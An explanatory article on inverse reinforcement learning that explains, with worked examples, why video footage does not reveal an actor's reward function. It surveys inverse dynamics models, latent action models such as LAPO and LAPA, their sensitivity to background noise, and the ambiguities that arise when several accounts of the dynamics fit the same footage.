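# Why watching behaviour on video does not reveal the reward function behind it

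## Inverse reinforcement learning and what a video leaves out

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it, and a computer searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the reward function has to be inferred from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stated the problem in 1998. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which contained the first machine-learning methods for solving it.

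Researchers in several fields want to infer reward functions from behaviour. Roboticists would like to learn them from people doing tasks such as scrambling an egg, which many people can do but nobody can write a good reward function for. Economists work on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want and computed the effect from that. In AI safety, Russell and others have proposed a more ambitious use of IRL, in which machines would learn human values that nobody has managed to write down.

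Video does not fit the problem as researchers usually state it, even though it seems an obvious source of data for that project because so much ordinary human behaviour is already on film. Explaining the mismatch takes a few definitions.

### The pieces of the problem

Take a woman driving home from work who comes to a junction. The motorway is usually quicker and the coast road is prettier.

The *state*, written s, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the car is, how fast it is moving and how heavy the traffic is. An *action*, written a, is something she can do in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. The *dynamics*, written T(s′ | s, a), are the probabilities of each possible next state, s′, given the present state and the action. Suppose the motorway is clear on nine evenings in ten, when the drive takes 18 minutes, and jammed on the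 other one, when it takes 38. These probabilities are part of the dynamics. The motorway drive takes 20 minutes on average, and the coast road always takes 30.

Her *policy*, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. For example, she might take the coast road three times out of four. Her *reward function*, R, might subtract a point for every ten minutes of driving and add two for a view of the sea. The *discount rate*, γ, often called the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the further off they are. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

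In IRL the researcher has all of this except R and the policy, and also has a record of what a *demonstrator* did. The record is a list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, each giving a state and the action the demonstrator took in it. The task is to find R.

Ramachandran and Amir argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that R is worth inferring, even though copying the policy would be simpler, because a reward function is the more compact and transferable description. If the council closes the coast road, a copy of the driver's habits is no help, but her reward function still ranks the remaining routes.

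### From choices to a reward

Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir compute a probability for each candidate instead of picking one. Bayes' rule gives the form:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The left-hand side is the probability of the reward function R given the data. P(R), the prior, is its probability before seeing the data. A researcher with no idea what to expect can spread the prior evenly over all rewards within some bounds, and one who thinks that most states hardly matter to the demonstrator can concentrate it near zero. Each factor P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) is the probability that a demonstrator with reward function R would take the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", since the right-hand side must still be divided by a constant to make the probabilities of all the candidates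 add up to one. The factors multiply because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator pursues reward under a policy that stays the same throughout, so she isn't experimenting with routes and her earlier trips don't change how likely she is to take each action in a given state.

Bayes' rule does not supply the factors themselves. For those a researcher needs a *behavioural model*, an assumed link between an agent's reward function and its policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate list three common ones: perfect optimality, Boltzmann-rationality, and a relative of the latter called causal entropy maximisation. They add that real people are more complicated than any of them. Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better actions are likelier but not certain:

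P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Z

Q\*(s, a, R) is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It depends on the dynamics, because computing it requires knowing what is likely to follow from a. The parameter α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. When α is zero, she chooses at random and her behaviour carries no information about R. As α grows, the probability that she picks the best action approaches one. Z is the sum of exp(α Q\*) over all the actions open to her, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

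In a made-up example, the researcher considers two reward functions for the driver and initially thinks them equally probable. Discounting is left out because it makes little difference over half an hour. Under the first reward function, the driver loses a point for every ten minutes of driving and cares about nothing else, so Q\* is −2 for the motorway and −3 for the coast road. Under the second, she also gets two points from the sea view, which raises Q\* for the coast road to −1. With α at 1, a driver who minds only the time takes the coast road on 27 per cent of evenings, and a driver who also likes the sea takes it on 73 per cent. One evening on the coast road therefore raises the probability of the sea-view hypothesis from 50 to 73 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 95 per cent. With α at 3, a single evening would raise it to 95 per cent, because a driver who minds only the time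 would rarely take the coast road by mistake.

Fields differ on whether to call these choices "slips". Ramachandran and Amir treat departures from the best action as errors. Economists who use much the same formula mostly assume, as Rawat and Rust explain, that people always do what is best for them at the time, and that choices only look inconsistent because the researcher cannot observe everything that influenced them. For example, the driver may have had a headache and wanted the quiet road.

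Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, and it came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. The demonstrators were simulated agents, so a complete and exact list of states and actions was available without extra work.

### A logged drive and a film of two pilots

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans examined this set-up in an essay for the value learning series on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They noted that it assumes the researcher already knows the dynamics and has data in the form of state-action pairs.

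The inference also depends on the dynamics. If, in the junction example, the motorway jams on eight evenings in ten instead of one, and the driver knows it, the average motorway drive takes 34 minutes. That is longer than the coast road, so even a driver who cares only about time has a reason to take the coast road. After the same three evenings, the probability of the sea-view hypothesis is then 78 per cent instead of 95. A researcher who still thought the motorway jammed on only one evening in ten would be too confident that the driver likes the view.

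Steinhardt and Evans think both assumptions are reasonable for an expert parking a car. Instruments can log the car's position and the signals to the steering wheel and brake, so each moment yields a state-action pair, and a car simulator can supply the dynamics.

Steinhardt and Evans then consider a video of two co-pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of the state. The camera may catch the pilots' shoulders and half the instrument panel but miss the altitude, the fuel and whatever is coming over the radio. Footage also tends to jump forward in time, and anything the pilots did during the jump is missing. The file doesn't mark where an action begins or which pilot performed it. One pilot may move the controls so slightly that it hardly shows. His nod to his colleague may matter more than anything else he does in that minute, although it has no effect on the plane until the colleague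 responds. Steinhardt and Evans compare the situation to a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the true state is hidden and only clues to it are available, with the researcher here being the one who has only the clues.

Such footage also lacks measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, which Russell asked for in his original statement of the problem, along with the agent's behaviour and a model of the environment. A camera mounted behind the pilots does not record what each of them was looking at.

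Website logs come much closer to the ideal than video does, because a site can store the page on the screen as the state and the clicks and scrolling as the actions. For this reason, Steinhardt and Evans found Facebook's logs more promising for IRL than YouTube's videos. But such logs capture little about the many people who hardly use computers, and preferences about physical activities are hard to learn from clicks.

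The assumption of known dynamics has since loosened. Rawat and Rust describe "model-free" methods that never estimate the dynamics, T, and work instead from observed triples of state, action and next state. These methods need no simulator, but every triple still includes a recorded action. Plenty of current work assumes both known dynamics and recorded actions. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) defines IRL as starting from a known transition function (the dynamics) and a set of expert trajectories.

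The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Road trips are an unusually easy case, though, because the sequence of positions on a road map shows which turns the driver took, so a record of states also reveals the actions. Few other human activities have this property, and flying a plane with a colleague certainly doesn't.

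### Why researchers want video anyway

Video is attractive because there is so much of it. YouTube reports that people upload more than 20 million videos to the site on an average day. Video appeals most to robotics researchers, because demonstrations on real robots are expensive and tied to one particular machine. In *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) note that human videos exist on a vastly larger scale than robot demonstrations but are not "action data" for robots.

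*Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 120,000 hours of available first-person footage that is usable only as video, compared with 12,000 hours that have reliable *action labels*, which are records or guesses of the action someone took at a given moment. The labels are scarce because producing them requires reconstructing the hands accurately, tracking the camera's movement and discarding the stretches where either goes wrong.

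Video without action labels can still be useful. Sun and colleagues trained a robot-control model to predict upcoming frames in 15,000 hours of first-person video, with no human action labels, before training it on robot demonstrations. Its average success rate on RoboDojo, a benchmark of manipulation tasks, was 9.45 per cent, against 3.15 per cent without the video stage. Replacing that stage with training on the 12,000 labelled hours and some robot data gave 6.42 per cent, but the two runs used different amounts of computing, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Sun and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model learning dynamics from the footage, meaning how objects and scenes change when hands act on them. This would help IRL with one of the two missing ingredients, but it does not provide the actions or reveal what the people in the footage wanted.

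Roboticists mean something somewhat different when they say that video lacks actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says that human videos contain no commands a robot could execute, and that visible hand motion does not translate directly into such commands. IRL needs the person's own action, whether or not a robot could repeat it. An exact log of a cook's hand movements would be good data for IRL, but a roboticist would still have to translate it into robot commands.

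Anyone who wants a reward function from video, then, has two inferences to make, from the frames to the actions and from the actions to the reward. In principle Bayes' rule can handle both together:

P(R | frames) ∝ P(R) × Σₕ P(frames | h) × P(h | R)

Here h is a possible history, a complete sequence of states and actions that could have produced the footage, and Σₕ is the sum over all such histories. P(frames | h) is the probability that h would produce this footage, and it is needed to infer actions from frames. P(h | R) is the probability of h for a demonstrator with reward function R, and it depends on the behavioural model and the dynamics. When sensors have logged every state and action, only one history is possible. The dynamics then contribute the same factor to P(h | R) whatever R is, so that factor cancels and the expression reduces to the simpler formula above. With video, the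 sum remains, and the dynamics still matter because they help determine which histories are plausible.

Nobody can add up every possible history behind even a minute of cockpit footage. As a practical shortcut, software can label the most likely action at each moment, and an IRL algorithm can then use those labels as though a sensor had recorded them. Anyone who does this also accepts the definition of an action that the labels are based on, including whether a pilot who hits an attacker by reflex has acted in the relevant sense.

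## How software infers actions from successive frames

Suppose two frames of the cockpit film are a tenth of a second apart, and in the later one a lever under the pilot's hand is slightly further forward. A viewer concludes that the pilot pushed the lever. Engineers train software to draw such conclusions in two main ways. They either show it some footage along with a log of the true actions, or give it footage alone and train it to produce a code for whatever changes from one frame to the next. They developed both methods to build agents that copy people, mostly in games, on computers and with robots, so nearly all the evidence on how well the methods work comes from those uses.

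### Learning from labelled footage

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates the action taken between two frames. This reverses the environment's dynamics, which determine the next state from the current state and an action.

In the best-known example, OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. The web has plenty of Minecraft footage, but it doesn't record which keys the player pressed. So the team paid contractors to play while software logged every keypress and mouse movement, and trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and kept about 70,000, discarding footage from other versions of the game or with overlays such as channel logos. They used the inverse dynamics model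 to label the remaining footage with actions, then trained a policy on it by *behavioural cloning*, which means adjusting the policy until it gives high probability to the actions in the data.

On contractor footage held back from training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6 per cent of keypresses right, and its predictions accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in mouse movements. An hour of play contains 72,000 actions, so this accuracy can still leave thousands of mistakes. Nobody had key logs for the web videos, so the accuracy there is unknown and may be lower. Partway through training, the policy's fit to the contractor data began to worsen while its fit to the web data kept improving. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or their footage may have looked different.

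Labelling proved much easier than imitation. A policy receives only past frames, so predicting the next keypress partly means predicting what the player is trying to do. An inverse dynamics model also receives later frames. If a tree trunk cracks and a log pops out, the player was holding down the attack button, whatever she wanted the wood for. Baker and colleagues found that their inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained by behavioural cloning on the same footage, and that even 100 labelled hours gave a fairly accurate model. This is encouraging for IRL because it suggests that a researcher could often work out what the player did before forming any view about what she wanted.

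At first, the policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further training with reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which take a skilled human more than 20 minutes to make.

### Screen recordings

Computer use suits this method because much of what a user does shows on the screen. As Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* points out, if a "K" appears, the user probably pressed the K key. The company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors and used it to label 11 million hours of video, about 160 times as much as OpenAI labelled. It then trained a computer-use agent on part of that video.

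Some actions, such as copying text, are harder to recover because the screen may hardly change. The evidence comes only when the text reappears elsewhere, perhaps minutes later. Standard Intelligence's model therefore processes all the frames of a long stretch together. It fills in the labels with the highest confidence first and uses them to infer the rest. The company also compared agents trained on these labels with agents trained on the contractors' true labels. Agents trained on the machine labels did better at mouse control but improved more slowly at typing, which the company blames on errors in the labels.

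*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. One model detects when each click, drag, scroll or burst of typing starts and ends, and another infers details such as where the click landed or what the person typed. Adding these steps to a small model's training data raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 desktop tasks, from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent. Lu and colleagues also had GPT-5 write a short "inner monologue" giving the intention behind each step, based on the action, the screen before and after, and what the narrator was saying around that time. These intentions are plausible but may not be the ones the person had.

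Several smaller models also infer actions from frames. The one in *Watch and Learn* (2025) takes two consecutive screens and predicts one of six actions: click, release, scroll, type, wait or move. open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B* was trained on 267 hours of play, with synchronised input logs, across 29 PC games. The model card for p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes its output as the inputs "visually implied by the frames", which fairly describes the most any of these models can recover.

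### Learning actions without labels

A cook's hand movements are much harder to log than keystrokes. Latent action models are an attempt to infer actions with almost no action labels. A *latent action* is a code for the change between two frames, which a model learns from video alone. Researchers hope this code will match the real action.

Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, set out the design that most later systems follow. Their method, LAPO, has four parts:

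1. An encoder takes the present frame, o, and the next frame, o′, and outputs a code, z. (It can also take some earlier frames.)
2. A bottleneck limits how much information z can hold. In LAPO, this step replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entries in a limited codebook.
3. A decoder takes o and z, but not o′, and produces a prediction of the next frame, ô′.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the loss, ‖ô′ − o′‖², which is the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

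The bottleneck prevents the encoder from passing the whole next frame to the decoder, leaving room in z only for what the decoder can't work out from the frames it already has. When a game character runs towards a gap, for example, the decoder can predict the scenery, the speed and the effect of gravity, but it can't tell whether the player has just pressed jump. The button press is a very compact way to supply that missing information. Schmidt and Jiang therefore hypothesised that a tight enough bottleneck would produce codes that correspond to the real actions, at least where the game involves no chance. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) later proved that a modified version of the method recovers suitable action codes under certain conditions.

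Schmidt and Jiang tried LAPO on 16 video games, and the codes often fell into clusters that matched the real controls. A cluster may correspond to jumping, but nothing in the video connects it to a button. They therefore trained a policy to predict codes from frames, then used labelled examples to learn a mapping from codes to buttons. About 200 examples were enough to beat an agent trained for four million steps by ordinary reinforcement learning.

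In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) applied the idea to 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games and allowed only eight codes. A person can play the resulting system by supplying a starting picture and picking one of the eight codes to generate the next frame. New players don't know what each code does, but its effect stays the same from one picture to another, and Bruce and colleagues compare the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller. They also used the codes to label videos of an expert playing CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly missing from the training footage. A policy trained on these labels, with 200 expert samples to map codes to controls, did as well as one trained on the expert's true actions.

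In *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024) moved from games to robots with a system called LAPA. They learned codes from pairs of frames, then trained a model to predict the code from an image and a written instruction. They fine-tuned this model on 150 robot demonstrations per task to produce motor commands. When the video consisted of 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, the robot scored an average of 34.0 per cent on three tabletop tasks, compared with 21.2 per cent after the same fine-tuning without any video. OpenVLA, a model trained on robot demonstrations with true action labels, scored 30.8 per cent when those demonstrations came from a single large dataset. With 54 trials per model, the difference between 34.0 and 30.8 could easily be due to chance. Even so, footage of human hands with no action labels was, surprisingly, about as useful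 as labelled footage of robots.

Ye and colleagues also compared LAPA with an inverse dynamics model in the style of OpenAI's, on a simulated block-pushing task. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks when 7,000 labelled runs were available. But when the unlabelled video showed real robots and the labels came from a simulator, the inverse dynamics model barely helped. It led to a success rate of 18.0 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent without video and 33.6 per cent for LAPA. An inverse dynamics model depends heavily on its labelled examples resembling the footage it has to label. Such examples are easy to collect for Minecraft, but no labelled dataset closely resembles a collection of home videos.

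### Robots trained on human video

*LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday tasks, far more human video than Ye and colleagues had used. It encodes each action as about 32 continuous numbers instead of an entry from a fixed list, because hand movements vary smoothly and a short list would blur them together. The model labelled up to 5,100 hours of the cleanest footage with these codes. A robot policy was trained to predict the codes, then trained on 250 hours of robot data and a few specific tasks.

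Xiang and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video. Over three real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, the success rate was 55.0 per cent with no human video, 63.3 per cent with 1,000 hours, 80.0 per cent with 3,000 and 85.0 per cent with 5,000. For comparison, they labelled the same footage with a hand tracker, which estimates hand positions in each frame, and used the hands' movement as the action. Those labels helped up to 3,000 hours, but at 5,000 hours the success rate was back at 55.0 per cent. They suspect that the tracker outputs plausible but wrong movements whenever a hand is hidden or the camera turns, and that these errors accumulate as the footage becomes more varied.

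Results like these are good evidence that the codes contain something useful for controlling a robot, but much weaker evidence that the codes are actions. In every one of these systems, a later stage of training uses true action labels, which lets the policy use the relevant part of the code and ignore the rest. Standard IRL has no such stage. If the code for some moment of the cockpit film mostly reflects the camera shaking, an IRL algorithm that takes the code as the action will treat the shaking as the pilot's choice.

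Signs of this problem appeared early. Ye and colleagues examined how LAPA's codes changed an image and found that some of them shifted the camera's viewpoint.

### Why the codes follow the largest change

*Exogenous change* is change between frames that the demonstrator did not cause, such as camera shake or a passer-by in the background. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what a latent action model does with it by studying a version simple enough to solve exactly. In their model, a frame is a list of numbers, and the next frame is

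o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the demonstrator's action and ε is the exogenous change, which they call noise. The encoder and decoder are linear, meaning that they only multiply by matrices and add:

z = Co + Do′

ô′ = Ao + Bz

Training chooses the matrices A, B, C and D. The code z has far fewer numbers than a frame, which makes it the bottleneck. Putting the three equations together gives the error in the predicted frame:

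ô′ − o′ = (A + BC + BD − I)o + (BD − I)(q + ε)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Zhang and colleagues first assume that the changes are uncorrelated with the contents of the present frame. The two terms then add separately to the average squared error, and training can remove the first one entirely by setting A to I − BC − BD. What remains is

loss = E‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖²

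where E stands for the average over the data. The matrix D compresses the total change into the code and B expands it again, so the loss measures how much of the change goes missing on the way.

Principal component analysis minimises this quantity. It summarises data with a few numbers by keeping the directions in which the data vary most and dropping the others, which gives the smallest possible squared error for a summary of that size. Training the linear latent action model therefore amounts to principal component analysis of q + ε. The loss depends only on this sum, so training does not favour the demonstrator's contribution to it.

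For example, suppose the code can hold only one number. The pilot's hand produces changes with a variance of 1, and the shaking camera produces unrelated changes with a variance of 4. Recording the hand's changes leaves an error of 4, while recording the camera's leaves an error of 1, so training will produce a code for the shaking.

Zhang and colleagues checked the analysis in simulations with 128 numbers per frame and eight per action. Evenly spread noise, like the grain from a camera sensor, did almost no harm when it was half as strong as the signal. Such noise adds the same variance in every direction, so the directions that varied most before still do. Noise from another agent is more harmful because it is concentrated in a few directions, as the actions are. When this noise was half as strong as the signal, the code picked up the demonstrator's actions first, and a code of exactly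 eight numbers was best. When it was twice as strong, the code picked up the other agent first, and no code size kept the noise out.

To remedy this, they supplied the true actions for 1 per cent of the examples and added a second term to the loss, which penalises codes that predict those actions poorly. In the simulation with strong noise, this was enough for the code to capture the demonstrator's actions again. They also suggest removing shaky clips from the training data.

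Practical systems use deep networks, so the linear result is only a guide to how they behave. It is also optimistic in assuming that actions are unrelated to what is in the frame, which is false of anyone who acts for a reason. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information the code held about the action.

### Experiments with moving backgrounds

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested the same worry on deep networks in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025). They used four simulated control tasks: a running cheetah, a running two-legged walker, a hopping one-legged body and a walking humanoid. They played one of 60 videos behind each body, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. They recorded 5,000 runs of each task and kept the true actions back for checking.

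One measure was how accurately a linear probe, a simple linear formula, could recover the true action from the code. The other was how well a policy trained on the codes performed, on a scale where 1 is the score of a policy trained on all the true actions.

After Nikulin and colleagues removed its codebook, LAPO coped with plain backgrounds but did badly with moving ones. A policy that copied only the few labelled runs did better there. They then made several changes to LAPO, including enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192, training the encoder on frames up to ten steps apart, and having the decoder predict a compact summary of the next frame instead of every pixel. These changes made the codes eight times better by the linear probe, but the policies' scores at most doubled and were only slightly higher than those of the policies that copied the labelled runs.

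The gap between an eightfold and a twofold gain arises because a code of 8,192 numbers contains nearly everything that happened between the frames, including the action. The probe can find the action only because it was trained on true actions. A researcher who has no true actions and hopes to use the code as the action in IRL gains very little from knowing that the action is somewhere in it.

Action labels made a much bigger difference. Latent action models need a few labels anyway to map latent actions to real controls, and Nikulin and colleagues also used those labels earlier, while the model was still learning the latent actions. Labelling about 2.5 per cent of the data raised performance 4.2-fold on average, to a score of 0.44. An ordinary inverse dynamics model trained on those labels alone was less accurate on new background videos, presumably because its training data included so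 few backgrounds.

In a further experiment, Nikulin and colleagues trained on video of three of the bodies and used labels only from the fourth. The labels again improved the latent action model, but the final policy was no better than one trained only to copy the labelled runs, without the video. This result is less encouraging for anyone hoping to train robots on video of people.

### Swapping the next frame

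A code can also go wrong by carrying part of the next frame itself, along with or instead of the movement that led to it. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested LAPA for this using videos of a robot arm and altered copies in which a different arm makes the same movements. They gave the encoder a present frame showing the original arm and a next frame showing the replacement, and gave the decoder the same present frame. If the code held only the movement, the decoder should have produced the original arm in its new position, but its output looked like the replacement.

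The test measured the match between images in decibels, where a loss of 10 means ten times the squared error. The output after swapping was 7.3 decibels worse than LAPA's normal prediction when compared with the original arm's next frame, or about five times the squared error. Compared with the replacement arm's next frame, it was only 1.9 decibels worse than LAPA's normal result on the altered videos. Without swapping, LAPA did only 1.4 decibels worse on the altered videos than on the originals, so the replacement arm's unfamiliar look can't explain a drop of 7.3.

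This happens because the loss requires the decoder to reproduce the whole next frame, including any change in the surroundings, and the decoder can get information about that change only from the code. For the linear model, Lee and colleagues prove that if the exogenous change is varied enough, a code that minimises the loss always contains some information about it. One robot arm never turns into another in real footage, so the 7.3-decibel figure doesn't show how much leaks through in an ordinary video. But the test confirms that the code can carry the appearance of the next frame in a widely used system trained on real images.

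### Remedies

Researchers had already found several fixes by trial and error. Lee and colleagues explain that each one works by making the code less sensitive to the surroundings.

One way to reduce the effect of background changes is to replace raw pixels with the output of a pretrained vision model such as DINOv2, which responds more to objects than to background details. A background change that alters many pixels may then alter the model's input only a little. Another is to use two recordings of the same action with different surroundings or camera angles. The encoder receives frames from one recording, and the decoder has to predict the next frame in the other. A passer-by visible in only one recording does not help with that prediction, so the encoder's code is less likely to include him.

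The third approach is to train the code to predict something that depends on the action and very little on the surroundings. The true action is the ideal target, and *LAFP* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that labelling around 10 per cent of the data consistently brings large gains in imitation. Where labels are scarce, developers have instead used robot skeletons or optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image is moving. Optical flow is easy to obtain because existing software can compute it for any video. It doesn't depend on the colour of the wallpaper, but it does include motion from passers-by and camera shake.

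The evidence on optical flow is mixed. Xiang and colleagues found it the most valuable of the extra terms in their loss. Without it, success on a hard set of simulated robot tasks fell from 89.3 to 77.8 per cent, although the predicted frames looked almost as accurate as before. But they trained the policy only on cleaned footage, which excluded clips that were mostly camera movement. In *Segment to Focus* (Fechner, Adnan and colleagues, 2026), a method based on optical flow hardly improved on LAPO on the four control tasks that Nikulin and colleagues used.

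Fechner and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, MaskLAM. Image-segmentation software traces the outline of the agent in every frame, and the loss counts only errors inside that outline. The encoder still receives the full frame, but a code that describes the background no longer reduces the loss. The table gives the resulting policies' average score as a percentage of the score of the expert that made the recordings.

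| Method | Addition to LAPO | Plain background | Moving background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAPO | None | 24 | 8 |
| LAOF | Optical flow of the agent | 7 | 9 |
| MaskLAM | Loss limited to the agent's outline | 49 | 36 |
| LAOM-Labels | 128,000 true action labels | 61 | 57 |

LAOM-Labels is Nikulin and colleagues' method with true actions supplied while the code is being learned. MaskLAM closed more than half of the gap between LAPO and LAOM-Labels without labels at that stage. On a second benchmark, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects in front of moving backgrounds, MaskLAM did at least as well as LAOM-Labels.

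MaskLAM still requires the agent to be identified, in these experiments by a box around it in the first frame. For the film of the two pilots, someone would have to choose one. Even then, if the analysis by Zhang and colleagues carries over, the code would capture whatever changes most inside the outline. Turbulence that throws the pilot's arm sideways changes more pixels than a deliberate touch on a switch.

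## When the frames cannot settle which action was taken

Footage sometimes fits several accounts of what the demonstrator did, and better software will not settle those cases. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) gives the example of a video of a television screen where the channel occasionally changes. Someone off camera may be using a remote control, or the television may be broken and changing channels by itself.

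To see what this does to IRL, suppose the channel changes in 30 per cent of time steps, with no pattern to when. At least three accounts fit:

- The set is faulty and changes channel by itself in 30 per cent of steps, and the viewer never touches the remote.
- The remote always works, and the viewer presses it in 30 per cent of steps.
- The remote works half the time, and the viewer presses it in 60 per cent of steps.

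The same video can support opposite conclusions about what a viewer wants, depending on how reliable we assume her remote is. If she is Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, the value of pressing minus the value of waiting is the log of the ratio of the probability of pressing to the probability of waiting. If the remote always works, she presses with probability 0.3 and the difference is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so she would generally rather leave the channel alone. If it works half the time, she presses with probability 0.6 and the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41, so she would generally rather change it.

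An inverse dynamics model would not help if the camera showed only the screen. After training on homes with good remotes, it would label each step as a press if the screen changed and as waiting if it didn't. In a home with a bad remote, it would miss the half of presses that don't change the screen.

### Why a longer video does not help

A long enough video reveals p(o′ | o), the probability of each next frame, o′, after the present frame, o. IRL needs the two quantities that combine to produce it:

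p(o′ | o) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) × π(a | o)

Here Σₐ is the sum over all the possible actions, p(o′ | o, a) is the probability of the next frame if the demonstrator takes action a, and π(a | o) is the probability that she takes it. Statisticians call this a mixture. For the television it comes down to

rate of change = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where r is the chance that the channel changes when the viewer presses, f is the chance that it changes when she doesn't, and p is how often she presses. The video supplies the 30 per cent on the left, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

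Schur proves that footage of a single demonstrator does not, in general, identify the policy and the dynamics. The proof is a small example in which two next frames are equally likely, and two accounts explain this even split. In both, the demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time. In the first account, each action always produces its own frame. In the second, each action produces its usual frame only three times in four, and the other frame otherwise. Swapping the names of the actions does not turn one account into the other.

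All three accounts of the television make the video equally probable. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative probabilities the same as in the researcher's prior, however long the video runs.

Knowing the dynamics would resolve the ambiguity. If tests show that the remote works half the time and the set never changes by itself, the viewer must have pressed it in 60 per cent of steps. Standard IRL avoids this ambiguity only by assuming that the dynamics are known, but much of the appeal of video is that a machine might learn the dynamics from it too. A machine would learn more about them from ten minutes of testing the remote than from a year of footage of the screen.

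### Comparing several viewers

Schur's own solution is to compare demonstrators. If the channel changes equally often whoever is watching, the natural suspect is the set. If it changes more often for some viewers than for others, and their sets are identical, the viewers must be doing something different. The formula becomes

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) × πₑ(a | o)

where e identifies the demonstrator. Only the policy, πₑ, differs from one demonstrator to another.

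Suppose three people watch identical sets, and the channel changes in 10 per cent of steps for Ann, 30 per cent for Bea and 50 per cent for Cat. A fault in the sets can't alone explain these differences. But each extra viewer adds one equation and one unknown, her own rate of pressing, so we still can't work out how often a set changes with or without a press. The channel may change only when someone presses, and every time they do, in which case the three press in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of steps. Or it may change in 10 per cent of steps without a press and 50 per cent with one, in which case Ann never presses, Bea presses half the time and Cat always presses.

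Among such accounts, Schur picks the one in which the actions differ least in their effects while still reproducing the data exactly. In general this means minimising det(TᵀT), where T is a matrix with one column of next-frame probabilities for each action. For the television, this quantity is (r − f)², so minimising it gives the weakest remote that could explain the differences between viewers, with Ann never pressing and Cat always pressing.

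Schur proves that this choice is correct, apart from the names of the actions, if the actions have distinguishable effects and the demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered". With three actions, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy of always taking the same action. To be sufficiently scattered, the demonstrators' policies must have weighted averages that cover the largest circle that fits inside this triangle. This doesn't require any demonstrator to always take the same action. Six demonstrators would be enough if each used two of the three actions in a ratio of three to one, and each had a different combination of favourite and second choice. With only two actions, the triangle shrinks to a line from "never press" to "always press", and the weighted averages must cover all of it, so at least one demonstrator must always press and at least one must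 never press.

This is a strong requirement. If the remote is perfect and Ann, Bea and Cat press in 10, 30 and 50 per cent of steps, a researcher who used the rule would conclude that Bea is indifferent between pressing and waiting, when the true difference in value is −0.85.

The condition also conflicts with the Boltzmann-rational model. However many actions there are, the region the demonstrators must cover touches every side of the space of possible policies, so each action must have at least one demonstrator who never takes it. But a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every available action at least occasionally, unless some value is infinite. Coming close to the condition may be good enough. If Ann pressed a perfect remote in 1 per cent of steps and Cat in 99 per cent, the estimate for Bea would be −0.87. But the demonstrators would have to differ this widely in every state, including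 those in which nearly everyone does the same thing.

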